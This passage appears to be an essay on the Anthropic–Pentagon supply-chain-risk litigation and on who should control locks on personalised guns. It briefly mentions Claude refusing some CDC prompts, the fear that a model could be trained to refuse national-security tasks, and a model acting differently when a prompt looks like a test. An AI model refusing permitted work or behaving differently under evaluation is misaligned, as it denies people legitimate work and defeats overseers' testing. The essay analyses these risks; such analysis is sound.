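Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" and could not see what the military did with the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the evidence. Anthropic hands over a finished model that does not change by itself, and cannot then access, alter or shut down the model. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and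 its cloud providers test before use. The ban on autonomous weapons was only a contract term, with no technical means of enforcement.

The government offered no evidence against this account. It backed away from its claim and argued instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

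A month later Anthropic lost a separate case in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over a designation under another law. The majority said the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the government had dropped its claim about post-deployment interference. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic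 as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely, based on the court's past record (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The courts disagreed about the law and about how much to defer to the Pentagon, but on the narrow question of a switch the evidence favours Anthropic. The fear about design is harder to dismiss, because a company can train a model to refuse certain tasks, and that refusal stays in the model after delivery. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Testing should find common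 refusals but could miss a rare one, especially if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test.

The owner of a self-locking rifle could be in the same position. Even without a radio link to the rifle, its maker might have decided years earlier when it would not fire.

The two sides also disagreed about Anthropic's role in overruling the restrictions. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. If Michael's account is right, the arrangement would have had the same weakness as the remote dispatcher, because a commander under attack may not have time to call.

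### Four holders of the key

Either someone can lock and unlock a personalised gun after it leaves the factory, or nobody can. Each choice prevents one kind of abuse and allows another.

| Who controls the lock | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A company, official or hacker disarms a defender | An attacker unlocks his own gun |
| The maker | A thief uses a stolen gun, or a known attacker keeps using his own | The company disarms customers over a debt, a dispute or a government's demand |
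| The police or a commander | A soldier or civilian goes on shooting after others have recognised the attack | Officials disarm people they dislike, or leave the guns of their allies working |
| Nobody | Anyone singles out a person to disarm after the sale | An attacker exploits a gap in the rules, and no one can close it |

The first row holds only if the user owns the pistol, which may not be true in a shared home. If the woman's partner bought the pistol and controls the phone app, he can delete her fingerprint without a remote switch or any help from the maker. A pistol for a household like hers should notify any authorised user whose access is removed, and preferably let her keep her own access.

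Police control could be even worse for her if her partner is a police officer. Requiring a second officer's approval and a permanent log would make it riskier for him to abuse that control, but it would also slow down a justified lock-out. The maker has no personal quarrel with her, but it is the least likely to know what is happening in her bedroom, and it can make the same mistake with every pistol it has sold.

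Giving nobody the key appeals to people who distrust all three possible keyholders. It resembles the proposal to fix ethics permanently in hardware. The maker still has a great deal of power because it writes the rules, and nobody can unlock the woman's pistol if those rules lock it wrongly.

In most homes, the owner is the best person to control a lock that checks the user's identity. An attacker who owns the gun would pass the check anyway, so letting him control the lock sacrifices very little protection. If the lock instead judges the user's purpose, owner control removes nearly all of its protection, because an owner planning an attack could switch it off. Nobody controlling such a lock remotely can be relied on to act in time.

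The case for outside control is strongest in the army. The rifle belongs to the state, and the soldier already has to obey orders about when to fire it. A commander who could lock it might stop a soldier who had begun killing civilians. But this would not protect civilians from a commander who had ordered the killing. Someone outside the unit would also need the power to lock the rifles, and the commander would have to be prevented from unlocking them alone.
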